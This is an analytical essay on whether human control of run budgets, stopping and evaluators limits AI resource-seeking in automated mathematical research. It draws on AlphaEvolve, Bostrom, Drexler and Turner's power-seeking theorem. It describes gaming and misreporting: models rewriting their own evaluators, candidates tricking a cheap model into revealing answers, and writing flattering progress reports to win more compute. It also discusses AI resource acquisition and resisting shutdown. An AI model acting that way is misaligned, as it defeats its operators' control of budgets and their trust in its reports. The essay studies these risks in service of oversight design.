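# Human-held outer loops and compute budgets as a safeguard for automated mathematical research

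## What an outer loop is and why control of it might matter

In automated mathematical research, an AI system looks for proofs or constructions largely on its own. A run is one attempt at a problem, from launch to stop, and can last from a few hours to several weeks. The outer loop is the set of decisions about runs that the search itself does not settle: which problem to work on, how much computing power to use, when to give up, and whether to try again. In many systems, people make these decisions or write the code that makes them, and a language model only proposes solutions. This arrangement may also work as a safeguard, because a model that cannot set its own budget may have no reason to seek more computing power, money or access.

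The worry behind that safeguard is older than the systems it applies to. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagined an AI whose final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The AI turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. All the harm comes from building the hardware, since the answer itself would hurt nobody. The scenario predates Bostrom, and the Alignment Forum's entry on the *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* traces it, with a "possibly", to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

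For the story to work, the AI needs a goal that it still holds after it finds a first plausible answer. It also needs freedom to plan, and Bostrom supposes that it plans as a maximizer, which will take any step that raises the chance of success even slightly if the step has no downside. Finally, it must be able to reach resources that nobody gave it, which Bostrom ensures by giving it what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no one can stop it. If any of these conditions is missing, the solar system survives. For example, a program that has no goal after answering one question has no use for a bigger computer, and a program that can only print text to a screen could not build one. Bostrom writes that such goals would be innocuous as limited objectives, though he doubts that a finite target is enough to limit them.

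On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Many in the field, including the newsletter Understanding AI, recalled Bostrom's scenario in which an AI turns the solar system into a computer to work on the hypothesis.

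This is weak evidence against Bostrom, and weak evidence for keeping budgets in human hands. Perhaps people controlled the machines and the model could not have obtained more computation. Perhaps it could have, but had no lasting goal that would make it try. Or the proof may have needed so little computation, compared with what Bostrom's AI consumes, that there was nothing to gain from seizing more. Any of these would explain why November was uneventful, and choosing among them requires a closer look at who decides what during a run.

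### Why a theorem-prover might want more computers

The example illustrates a more general claim called instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some intermediate goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These intermediate goals include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and the acquisition of resources. For example, more computing power would help both an agent that counts grains of sand and an agent that calculates decimals of pi.

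Bostrom grants that the thesis has exceptions. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to get them or cannot turn them into anything useful, and an agent among equally powerful rivals may find none left to take. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow goes further. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, he tests the thesis with decision theory and concludes that if an agent's desires are random, we should not give better than even odds that it will make choices that help it acquire resources. One reply is that his models include no action that resembles gathering resources for later use, so they cannot show whether an agent would do this.

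This dispute matters less for mathematical search than it might, because people don't pick the goals at random. They choose problems where they expect computation to help, and it does. One example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and rewrites programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran it on one inequality with between 2 and 20 parallel threads. The runs with 20 threads beat the best published bound much sooner but cost more in total. Whether a model has any way to act on that fact depends on the design of the search.

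### One search, two loops

One circle-packing problem is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the best known total was 2.634 until AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586, and a later system, ShinkaEvolve, reached 2.63598.

Google Cloud uses this problem in its tutorial for AlphaEvolve. The run starts from a crude program that puts one circle in the middle, eight in a ring around it, sixteen in an outer ring and one in a corner. Gemini, Google's language model, rewrites the part of the program between two markers. An evaluator, which is code that scores candidates without relying on the model's judgment, then runs the new version and adds up the radii. If any circles overlap, the score is minus infinity, and Gemini gets a note on what went wrong for its next attempt. Early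 candidates score between 0.8 and 1.0, later ones improve on that, and the run stops after ten candidates. The inner loop is this repeated process in which a model proposes, tests and revises candidate solutions.

The operator, meaning the person or team that launches the run and is responsible for it, decided in advance to use 26 circles and ten candidates rather than ten thousand. Those choices belong to the outer loop, and nothing in the inner loop explains them.

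The term also has a narrower use. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) hands the whole search to an agent, a language model that acts through tools over many steps and decides each step itself. When one session of the agent ends, another begins with an empty working memory and the same database of past attempts. The paper calls this succession of sessions the outer loop. The wider sense is the useful one for safety questions, because the narrower one does not cover the size of the budget.

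### Six decisions and who can hold them

The outer loop contains six decisions: the goal, the evaluator, the total budget, the allocation of that budget, when to stop and when to restart. Any of them can lie with a person who watches the run and changes course. It can lie with code that people wrote beforehand, such as a search program, which decides which past candidates the model sees next. Or it can lie with the model. A limit that someone types into a settings file before launch belongs with the code, even though a person chose the number, because nobody reconsiders it while the run goes on. In the circle-packing search the possibilities look like this:

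| Decision | A person during the run | Code written beforehand | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Switches to 32 circles after seeing early results | Works through a fixed list of problems | Picks a packing problem that looks more promising |
| Evaluator | Tightens the overlap check after spotting a cheat | Applies one check to every candidate | Rewrites the check |
| Total budget | Grants another hundred candidates | Holds the total at ten candidates | Buys or takes more machine time |
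| Allocation | Orders an end to ring layouts | Picks high-scoring candidates for the next prompt | Chooses which layouts to develop and test |
| Stopping | Ends the run by hand | Halts at the cap | Judges that the search has stalled and quits |
| Restarting | Relaunches from a new starting program | Opens a new session whenever one ends | Launches a fresh copy of itself |

How the evaluator scores candidates is a human decision that is easy to overlook. In circle packing, for example, somebody has to choose how much overlap counts as none. *ThetaEvolve* reports that one system allows an error of a millionth, another allows a ten-millionth, and AlphaEvolve allows none. A loose evaluator can also reward the wrong thing. On a signal-processing task, the system of Farahbakhsh and colleagues scored 0.9259 under an evaluator from earlier work, which let programs score well without solving the problem.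 After they corrected the evaluator, the score was 0.7948. A model that could edit its own evaluator would be able to raise its score more easily that way than with any amount of extra computing power, which is one reason to keep the evaluator out of its reach. Designs differ in how much control over evaluation they give the model. In *Organon* (2026), the agent may revise its internal protocol for evaluating candidates, along with the rules for choosing which candidates to build on and which to keep.

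The total budget, the allocation within it and the decision to stop or restart are even easier to confuse, since all three concern how much computation goes where. Current systems separate them. In AlphaEvolve, as Google DeepMind (2025) describes it, an evolutionary algorithm in the program database determines which programs go into future prompts, so code largely controls allocation. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives part of that job to a language model, which decides which candidates get a full test. The system matched its baseline with 59 to 82 percent fewer full tests. The model thus gained considerable influence over the search, while the people who set up the experiment kept control of the total budget.

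Control over stopping can also be split. In *AlgoEvo* (2026), the agent picks one operation after another until it ends the search or the budget runs out, so it can spend less than its limit but not more. The agent of Farahbakhsh and colleagues closes a session when it judges that it has stalled, or when a long working memory has become more expensive than a fresh start. A new session then begins automatically, within a spending limit of $10 on some tasks and $100 on others. A model that can end its session this way has some control over when a new attempt begins, but none over the spending limit.

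Bostrom discusses a safeguard similar to the human-held budget, which he calls stunting. It includes running an AI on slow hardware or with little memory. He warns that the AI may find a way around limits that are too light, while limits that are too heavy may leave it too weak to be worth having. He allows that hardware limits might serve as an auxiliary control during development. A budget for a mathematical run is milder than stunting, since it can leave the model's abilities untouched and restrict only how long it may use them.

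### Incentive and tendency

Two different things can lead a model to gather resources, and control of the outer loop bears on them differently.

A model's situation gives it an incentive to seek resources when more compute, money, time or access would raise its reward and some action open to it would get more. The allocator of Dai and colleagues meets only the first condition. They write *Q*\*(*b*) for the best score among fully tested candidates once the search has used an amount *b* of resources. A larger *b* can only add candidates to this set, so *Q*\* never falls as *b* grows. If we treat the score as the allocator's reward, more budget is always at least as good as less. But the total budget, *B*, is set from outside, and in the circle-packing experiment the allocator can only test each candidate in full or discard it, neither of which increases *B*. If it could also buy a hundred more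 tests on the operator's account, it would have the incentive, even though the model itself would be the same.

A model's incentive to seek a larger budget depends on how much the extra tests would improve its results. When Farahbakhsh and colleagues had their agent speed up a small program on a simulated processor, the running time was down to 1,016 cycles after $25 of model use and 960 after $100. It was still 960 at $118, so more money would have helped early on, but the last $18 brought no improvement.

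A model can gain resources without being able to buy them directly. Suppose a person controls the budget and decides whether to extend a run by another week based on progress reports the model writes. The model can then get more compute by writing encouraging reports, so it again has an incentive to seek more, even though a person controls the budget. A cap of ten candidates, by contrast, ends the run at ten regardless of what the model writes.

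A resource-seeking tendency is a model's learned inclination to gather resources, whether or not the present task rewards it. Suppose a model is asked to pack a single circle into a unit square, and it finds the best possible radius, one half, on its first attempt. If it was trained on tasks where longer runs and more helpers usually raised the score, it might request a hundred machines anyway. More machines could not improve the result, so the task gives the model no incentive to request them, and the request comes from the learned tendency alone.

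Writers on instrumental convergence have sometimes conflated incentives with tendencies. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro wrote of "basic drives" in advanced AI, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom objects to the word "drive", pointing out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The distinction matters in practice because an operator can look for an incentive before launch, by going through the actions open to the model and asking what each would do to the budget, and can remove it by closing off the relevant actions. A tendency can be seen only in the model's behaviour, and closing off an action restrains the tendency but doesn't remove it.

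People who accept all of this can still disagree about what human-held outer loops achieve. One view is that they remove a model's incentive to seek a larger budget or a longer run, because it cannot get either. Another is that the incentive comes from training, where the model learns what earns reward, and that the resulting habits carry over into every run, whoever controls the budget. A third is that the arrangement will not last, because developers who let the model direct more of the search will get better results for less money, and their competitors will have to follow.

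## How AlphaEvolve divides decisions between people, a fixed program and a language model

These three views differ over which decisions a model controls and what it could do with that control. AlphaEvolve is a useful example because Google has published its design, many of its failures and the settings it offers to customers. The system builds on FunSearch (2023), in which a language model repeatedly rewrote one short Python function and found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find large sets of points with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of code, and it needs only thousands of samples from stronger models, whereas FunSearch used millions from a small one.

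A diagram in the white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) divides the work between a human, who defines "What?", and AlphaEvolve, which figures out "How?". This division is too coarse for safety questions because "AlphaEvolve" covers both the language model and the ordinary code that calls it. That code, which Google's engineers wrote in advance, makes most of the decisions about where effort goes.

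### One pass through the loop

The kissing number is the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is six in the plane and twelve in three dimensions. In 11 dimensions it is unknown, but the best known arrangement had 592 balls until AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

The operator starts with a program that runs, even if it performs badly. Its functions can just return a constant. The operator places the two markers around the code that the model may rewrite, and decides whether the program should write down an arrangement directly, build one from a rule, or search for one. Novikov and colleagues suspect that rules work better when the best solution is highly symmetric, and that searches work better when it is not.

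The operator also writes the evaluator. For the kissing number, Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of balls in advance and asked for a direction for each. Their evaluator placed balls of radius 1 in those directions, with their centres at distance 2 from the middle. If two centres were a distance *d* of less than 2 apart, it added a penalty of 2 − *d*, so two centres 1.9 apart added 0.1 to the total. A total of zero means the arrangement is valid. Rounding errors usually keep the total slightly above zero, so the researchers accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰, small enough for a mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

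They could have counted overlapping pairs instead, but that count stays the same when two overlapping balls move slightly apart and still overlap. The penalty falls, so the search can detect the improvement. On a related problem about touching cylinders, Georgiev and colleagues found that the search was faster and more successful with a graded score of this kind than with a count.

Two options complicate the evaluator's role. An operator can order the tests by difficulty, so that only candidates that pass the easier tests go on to the harder ones. Code then determines which candidates get more machine time. An operator can also choose to make a language model's judgment part of the evaluation. The model grades qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity, and its grades are used to steer the search or discard candidates.

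AlphaEvolve can even improve its own checks. In *AI as a research partner* (2025), Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan describe a search for "gadgets", small structures that researchers use to prove that a problem is hard even to solve approximately. Checking a gadget took a lot of computation. AlphaEvolve made the check 10,000 times faster, so the search could cover much larger gadgets. The researchers verified the final gadgets with the original slow algorithm, so a mistake in the fast check could have wasted effort but could not have produced a false theorem.

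Once the run begins, Google's code controls it. A database stores the candidates with their scores, and its design borrows from two older methods. One, called MAP-Elites, keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds, not just the best overall. The other divides the candidates into "islands" that develop separately, so that one early success does not crowd out everything else. The code draws a parent from this database for the model to edit, along with other candidates as inspiration. If the code never draws from a line of search, that line gets no further work, and the model can affect the draw only through the programs it writes.

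The code then assembles a prompt from the problem description, the parent, the other candidates and their scores. The operator can add equations, research papers or advice. Another option gives the model a larger part by letting it suggest instructions for later prompts. AlphaEvolve stores these instructions in a second database and improves them in the same way as the programs. When Novikov and colleagues switched this option off in a search for faster matrix multiplication, the results were worse for the same compute budget.

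The model acts only at this stage, when it returns a list of replacements, each pairing a passage in the current program with the text to put in its place. It can change anything within the marked code. In the matrix search, the edits changed the optimization method, the starting values, the quantity to minimize and the range of settings to try. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method of this kind, from 1969, needed 49.

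Code applies the replacements, the evaluator runs the new program, and the result goes into the database with its score before the next draw begins. The model's only information about earlier passes is what the code puts into the prompt.

In this design, the model cannot request a longer run or a bigger machine, because the code uses its reply only as an edit to a program. But the evaluator runs the edited program, which can do anything the evaluator's machine allows. If that machine has open internet access and a stored password for a cloud account, a candidate program could in principle rent more computers. In its *AlphaEvolve API reference*, Google Cloud tells customers to inspect each candidate before running it, reject code that uses certain risky commands, and stop any candidate after at most 30 minutes. Customers have to build these checks themselves.

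### The time limit inside a candidate

A call to a language model is slow compared with testing one arrangement of points, so a search that got only one arrangement from each call would spend nearly all its time waiting for the model. Georgiev and colleagues had this difficulty with their first problem. They later adopted what they call search mode, which became their standard method when they wanted a good construction and did not need to understand how the program found it.

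In search mode, the model edits a program that searches for constructions. The evaluator gives this program the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. The program's score is the score of the best construction it finds in that time. One call to the model can therefore lead to tests of millions of constructions.

This lets the model make a small allocation decision. It cannot extend the 100 seconds, but the program it writes determines how to use them, for instance on many random starting points or on polishing one good arrangement. Broad searches can do well early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments can do better later. The time limit also makes total machine time easy to predict. At 100 seconds each, a thousand candidates use about 28 hours, whatever methods the model uses.

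In one side experiment, the candidate programs could also spend play money while trying to guess hidden mathematical functions. A correct guess earned 1,000 units, looking up one value of the function cost 1, and each question to a language model that knew the answer cost 10. The researchers set these prices, so a program could do better by choosing its questions well, but the best programs mostly learned to trick a cheap model into revealing the function.

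### What time, money and advice bought

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. Georgiev and colleagues, including Terence Tao, report similar results on 67 problems, with many matches, several improvements and some failures. Setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours.

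Some of these results were very cheap. On one inequality about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, the least expensive way to beat the published bound was to run the cheapest model many times, which cost a few dollars in model fees. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a stronger one, but it cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. If the calls are equally long, its total cost is between a seventh and a fifteenth of the stronger model's. But on a harder problem, about objects called Nikodym sets, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheaper one, perhaps because weaker models add variety.

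Each parallel thread makes its own calls to the model, so adding threads raises the total cost, and doubling them roughly doubles the rate of spending. Georgiev and colleagues recommend many threads for someone in a hurry and a few threads over a longer time for someone who wants to save money. The operator has to make this choice, because it depends on how much they value getting an answer sooner.

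The decision to run longer also improved some results. On another inequality of the same family, where higher numbers are better, a quick experiment raised the best known bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 by a different method. When Georgiev and colleagues saw this, they let their own search continue. After a few hours it had also found that method, and after several more it reached 0.961. On a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, a longer run improved the first result from 1.1479 to 1.1584, but mathematicians later reached 1.1731 with methods closer to the original ones.

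In other cases the researchers stopped early. They gave up on a problem about packing squares because they thought a better construction was unlikely to exist. Elsewhere they had an idea for further advice but no time to try it. They write that human time and the length of the paper, not computing capacity, determined where the study ended. More compute was available and would probably have improved some of the results.

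Advice from people often improved AlphaEvolve's results when more running time had not. One problem, which goes back to Paul Erdős, asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running total of every second term, every third term, or the terms at any other regular spacing always stays between −2 and 2. Without advice, AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before progress slowed. The researchers then suggested sequences that are at least approximately multiplicative, meaning that the 15th term, for example, is the product of the third and the fifth. With this hint, AlphaEvolve reached 380 in the same time. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

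On a problem about sets of whole numbers whose differences cover a long range, the score to beat was 2.6571, where lower is better. AlphaEvolve could not beat it alone, but reached 2.6390 after the researchers supplied code for a known construction. Another problem was to choose as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but had failed to find them in months of trying. AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days after the researchers advised it that the best solutions were probably almost symmetric and had most of their points near the edge.

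In one case, the researchers' only advice to AlphaEvolve was that a better answer existed. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid-like plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set small. In a plane with *q*² points, AlphaEvolve first found sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. The researchers then reran the experiment and told it that a set could leave out about *q*^(3/2) points. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later found ones that matched it. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this raises the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about a million.

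The paper reports these comparisons as individual experiments, not as averages over many runs, so luck may explain part of the gains. The pattern is still convincing, because Georgiev and colleagues also found that experts in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. This suggests that people who hold the outer loop both limit the search and supply information that it would otherwise need compute to find, if it could find it at all.

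AlphaEvolve also needs a score that rises gradually as the objects it searches for improve, which matters when comparing it with the large proofs of 2026. Google Cloud warns customers that yes-or-no scores give the search too little guidance, and Lean either accepts or rejects a proof. For one problem about finite planes and spaces, Georgiev and colleagues therefore used three systems. AlphaEvolve found a construction, the reasoning system Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The researchers chose which results to pass on, and when a similar construction in four dimensions led to a proof too hard for AlphaProof, they checked it by hand.

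### The limits an operator sets today

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to a note added to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025). The product divides the work much as the research system does. Google supplies the models, the database and the code that writes the prompts, and the customer must supply the evaluator, as Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* explains. The main settings for a run, from Google Cloud's API reference, are these:

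| Setting | Default | Allowed values | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates to generate and test | 100 | 2 to 100,000 | Total budget |
| Running time | 24 hours | Up to 7 days | Total budget |
| Candidates in progress at once | 1 | 1 to 30 | Speed of spending |
| Idle time before the run pauses | 5 hours in the US and EU regions, 2 hours in the global one | Up to the default | Stopping |
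| Language models | One, which Google selects | One or two, each with a share of the calls | Allocation |

If the evaluator returns several scores, the operator can also set the probability that the code picks a parent from the candidates that no other candidate beats on every score. Google also limits each project to 30 active runs per region.

The run ends at whichever limit it reaches first. If every candidate takes the full 30 minutes to evaluate and 30 are always in progress, only 10,080 can be evaluated in a week, so a cap of 100,000 would never be reached. The evaluator runs on the customer's machines, and Google's settings limit the number of candidates but not the computing power each one uses. A hundred candidates at 30 minutes each add up to 50 hours of computing, which could be on one ordinary processor or on a large cluster, depending on where the evaluator sends them. An operator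 who wants a firm limit on total compute has to set a separate one on those machines.

The model that writes the candidates cannot change any of these settings. But the service grants permissions to accounts, so anyone with an editor's or administrator's permissions can start, stop or resume a run, and so can software that uses their login. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes instructions that Google already offers for coding assistants to configure, launch and monitor runs. People therefore control the budget only as long as the operator reserves these permissions for them.

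### When to stop restarting

None of these settings ends a run when it stops making progress, or counts failed runs. Google Cloud's *Execute and monitor results* advises operators to watch for such problems themselves. To decide well whether to continue, an operator has to consider what repeated failure implies about the method.

Suppose an operator gives even odds that a method can solve a problem. If it can, each restart independently succeeds with probability 0.02; otherwise, every restart fails. If the method can work, fifty restarts all fail with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.364, so at least one succeeds with probability of about 0.64.

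Now suppose that all fifty have failed. There are two ways this could have happened. Either the method can work and was unlucky, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.364 = 0.182 at the start, or it cannot work, which had a probability of 0.5. The probability that the method can work is now 0.182 / (0.182 + 0.5), or about 0.27. The same calculation for other numbers of failures gives:

| Failed restarts | Probability that the method can work | Chance that the next restart succeeds |
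|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0% |
| 25 | 0.38 | 0.75% |
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.53% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.23% |

Before starting, the operator had a 32 percent chance of success from fifty restarts. Another fifty now offer 17 percent for the same price.

Whether to continue depends on how much a solution is worth. Suppose a restart costs $10 and a solution is worth $1,500. The first restart is worthwhile, since a 1 percent chance of $1,500 is worth $15. After 35 failures, the next restart is worth only $9.91, and the operator should stop because further failures would only lower the odds. If the solution were worth $3,000, the same reasoning would have the operator stop after 80 failures.

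The answer depends heavily on the first guesses. If a working method succeeded only once in 200 restarts, fifty failures would be likely even if the method could work, and they would lower the probability that it can from 0.50 to only 0.44. The calculation also applies to only one method at a time. An operator who adds a hint as useful as the one about multiplicative sequences has a new method, and the earlier failures are much weaker evidence about it. After a long series of failures, it may therefore be better to spend an hour looking for advice than to run another fifty restarts.

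The operator could work out the number 35 beforehand and let code decide when to stop. Leaving that decision to a model that is rewarded for solutions but not penalized for restarts would be riskier. The chance of success never quite reaches zero, so another attempt would always raise the model's expected reward.

### Computing power that people asked for

AlphaEvolve has also freed up computing resources for Google on a large scale. Its best-known result of this kind involves Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, which no new job can use. AlphaEvolve's task was to find a rule for placing jobs that would waste less capacity.

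The rule AlphaEvolve found fits in a few lines. For each machine, let *c* be the share of the free processing power that the job would take, and *m* the share of the free memory. The machine's score is −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*), and the job goes to a machine with a high score. The sum *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would take equal shares of both free resources. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free scores −3, while one with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free scores −5.8. The job therefore goes to the first machine, leaving half of its free processors and memory for the next job.

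Google's engineers tested the rule in a simulator, on data the search had not seen, before they introduced it across all data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. Borg still decides which machines can run a job, and the rule only ranks them. Novikov and colleagues write that they preferred this approach to deep reinforcement learning partly because people can read and debug the result.

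AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the model that writes its candidates. It found a better way to split up a matrix calculation, which made that step 23 percent faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. These figures are consistent if the step takes about a twentieth of the training time. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the same numbers as the white paper for the data centres and for training, but it says that days of automated work replaced weeks of engineering, while the white paper says several months. In a separate project, AlphaEvolve made attention, an important step in running such models, 32 percent faster on one type of hardware.

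According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, the company now regularly uses the system in designing its AI chips. The system also helped cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20 percent.

AlphaEvolve freed up thousands of machines, but it lacked the incentive to gain computing power that drives Bostrom's scenario. People chose the goal of saving compute, and the score measured how well a candidate did in a simulator or on a test machine. The search had finished before Google used the results, so the recovered capacity could not extend the run or raise any candidate's score. Faster training does benefit later versions of Gemini, some of which may write candidates for AlphaEvolve, but Google's staff decide what to do with the time saved.

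## The case that human-held budgets remove the incentive to seek resources

AlphaEvolve had no use for the machines it freed. Some writers think a far more capable system would also have no use for extra machines, as long as people gave it a finite task and fixed resources. They made this argument about AI in general, well before the proofs of 2026, but it fits mathematical search unusually well.

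### Bounded tasks and tools

The engineer K. Eric Drexler gives the fullest version of this case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes advanced AI as a growing set of services, such as translation or engineering design, rather than a single agent with plans for the world. A service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Drexler accepts instrumental convergence but stresses that Bostrom's account applies to agents whose final goals concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, however much intelligence that takes. Acquiring a data centre would not help with that sentence, so the effort would be wasted.

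Bostrom also holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite this as a warning that a highly intelligent machine might pursue a foolish goal, but Drexler concludes that it could also have a small one, and that more intelligence does not make a bounded task open-ended. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky remarking in about 1990 that an AI set to play the best possible game of chess might convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. The problem is asking for the best possible game, since a program that has to return a good move within three minutes has no time to build anything.

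Drexler lists theorem proving among the tasks that intelligent systems can perform without being agents in Bostrom's sense, and considers skill at it less worrying than skill at acting in the physical world or influencing people. He also disputes the common assumption that stronger optimization makes a system more dangerous. If the objective is limited in time and scope and penalizes resource use and side effects, any plan unrelated to the task lowers the system's score, so stronger optimization removes more of these plans. Developers can set the penalty for computing above its market price to shape the system they get.

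Drexler's more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* extends the argument to AI agents. He grants that a system with persistent, unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources and might get around its constraints, but he attributes such goals to the design of the system and its tasks, not to high capability. He models large projects on the kind of organisation that sends spacecraft to the Moon, where some teams propose plans, others choose among them, and operational units carry out tasks with set scopes and budgets. A footnote lists remaining dangers, including models that exploit flaws in their scoring and models that only appear to share their developers' aims.

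Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different safeguard seven years before Drexler's report. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a research group that was trying to design a safe superintelligent agent, and asked why the system had to be an agent. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky calls such a program a tool. It works out which action would maximize some quantity, given its data, and reports the answer, whereas an agent would also carry out the action. Since the tool isn't instructed to raise the quantity in the real world, Karnofsky sees no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

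One objection was that a tool may need more data to score its options well, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky replies in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, that the tool treats its data as fixed and, if more would help, reports this and suggests how to get it. The same arrangement for computing power would be a human-held budget with a channel for requests. Karnofsky also expects that a tool could take part in a self-improvement process that ends after a set number of rounds.

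Drexler limits the task and its resources, so that gathering more would be a waste. Karnofsky instead lets the system recommend more resources, and relies on it having no stake in whether people agree.

### A model of one run

A small calculation shows what a fixed budget does. Let *p*(*B*) be the probability that a run with budget *B* solves its problem, and let *V* be the value of a solution to whatever plans the run. Suppose the planner can buy extra compute *x* at a cost of *c*. It gains by doing so when

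[*p*(*B* + *x*) − *p*(*B*)] × *V* > *c*.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the method can work at all, and that each $10,000 of compute halves the remaining chance of missing a solution that the method could find. Then *p*(*B*) = 0.6 × (1 − 2^(−*B*/10,000)). If a solution is worth $200,000, the figures are:

| Budget | Chance of success | Value of another $10,000 of compute |
|---|---|---|
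| $10,000 | 30.0% | $30,000 |
| $20,000 | 45.0% | $15,000 |
| $30,000 | 52.5% | $7,500 |
| $40,000 | 56.3% | $3,750 |
| $50,000 | 58.1% | $1,875 |

A planner that chooses the whole budget at launch and pays the full price stops at $30,000, because the next $10,000 of compute would be worth only $7,500. Making the solution a thousand times more valuable raises the stopping point only to $130,000, because the chance of success never exceeds 60 percent. So on a problem with returns like these, a planner that pays for its compute does not turn the solar system into computers. A planner that spends the operator's money and is judged only on the result has a *c* of zero and never stops buying, just as a model that pays nothing for restarts never stops restarting.

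Now suppose that a person fixes the budget at $10,000 and that nothing the planner does can change it. The planner then has no *x* to buy and no comparison to make. It can improve its chances only by using the $10,000 better. If it spent $500 on a hopeless attempt to get more, its chance of success would fall from 30 to 28.9 percent, a loss worth about $2,100. This illustrates Drexler's point about waste. Under a fixed budget, a planner whose goals are limited to this run does worse by seeking resources, and a more capable planner would be better at recognizing this.

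### Why the options have to be within reach

The calculation assumes one goal, finding a solution. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) covers goals in general and gives the first formal theory of when seeking power is optimal. Its results depend on what the agent can reach, so defenders of human-held budgets can also draw on it.

The setting is a world made up of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it in a state *s* as

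POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent starting in *s* can collect, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, leaves only the reward the agent can still influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

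Suppose a run will settle permanently into one of several final results. It can reach three with its present machine, or five others if it first acquires a bigger one. If the reward for each result is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of *n* rewards is *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so POWER is 3/4 with the present machine and 5/6 with the bigger one. It is 1/2 for an agent that has been shut down and can only stay in one state.

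These averages depend on how we draw the rewards. The theorem avoids this with a symmetry condition, which requires the options available after one action to contain a copy of those available after the other. The example meets this condition because we can pair each of the three results with a different one of the five. If a reward function makes it best to keep the present machine, swapping the rewards within each pair makes the bigger machine best. So every reward function that favours staying has a partner that favours acquiring, and some that favour acquiring are left over. If all the rewards differ, the bigger machine is best in five eighths of their possible arrangements.

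The main theorem applies this reasoning to agents that maximize their long-run average reward. It implies that such agents tend to avoid shutdown, which leads to a single final state, because staying active usually leads to many. In Pac-Man, for instance, dying immediately leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of endings possible. Turner and colleagues infer that such an agent would generally stop people from switching it off if it physically could.

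The theorem compares only outcomes that the agent can reach from its current state. If we delete the action that gets the bigger machine, the five extra results may still exist, but no policy leads to them. The agent's POWER is then 3/4 whatever it does, and the theorem no longer implies anything about acquiring a bigger machine.

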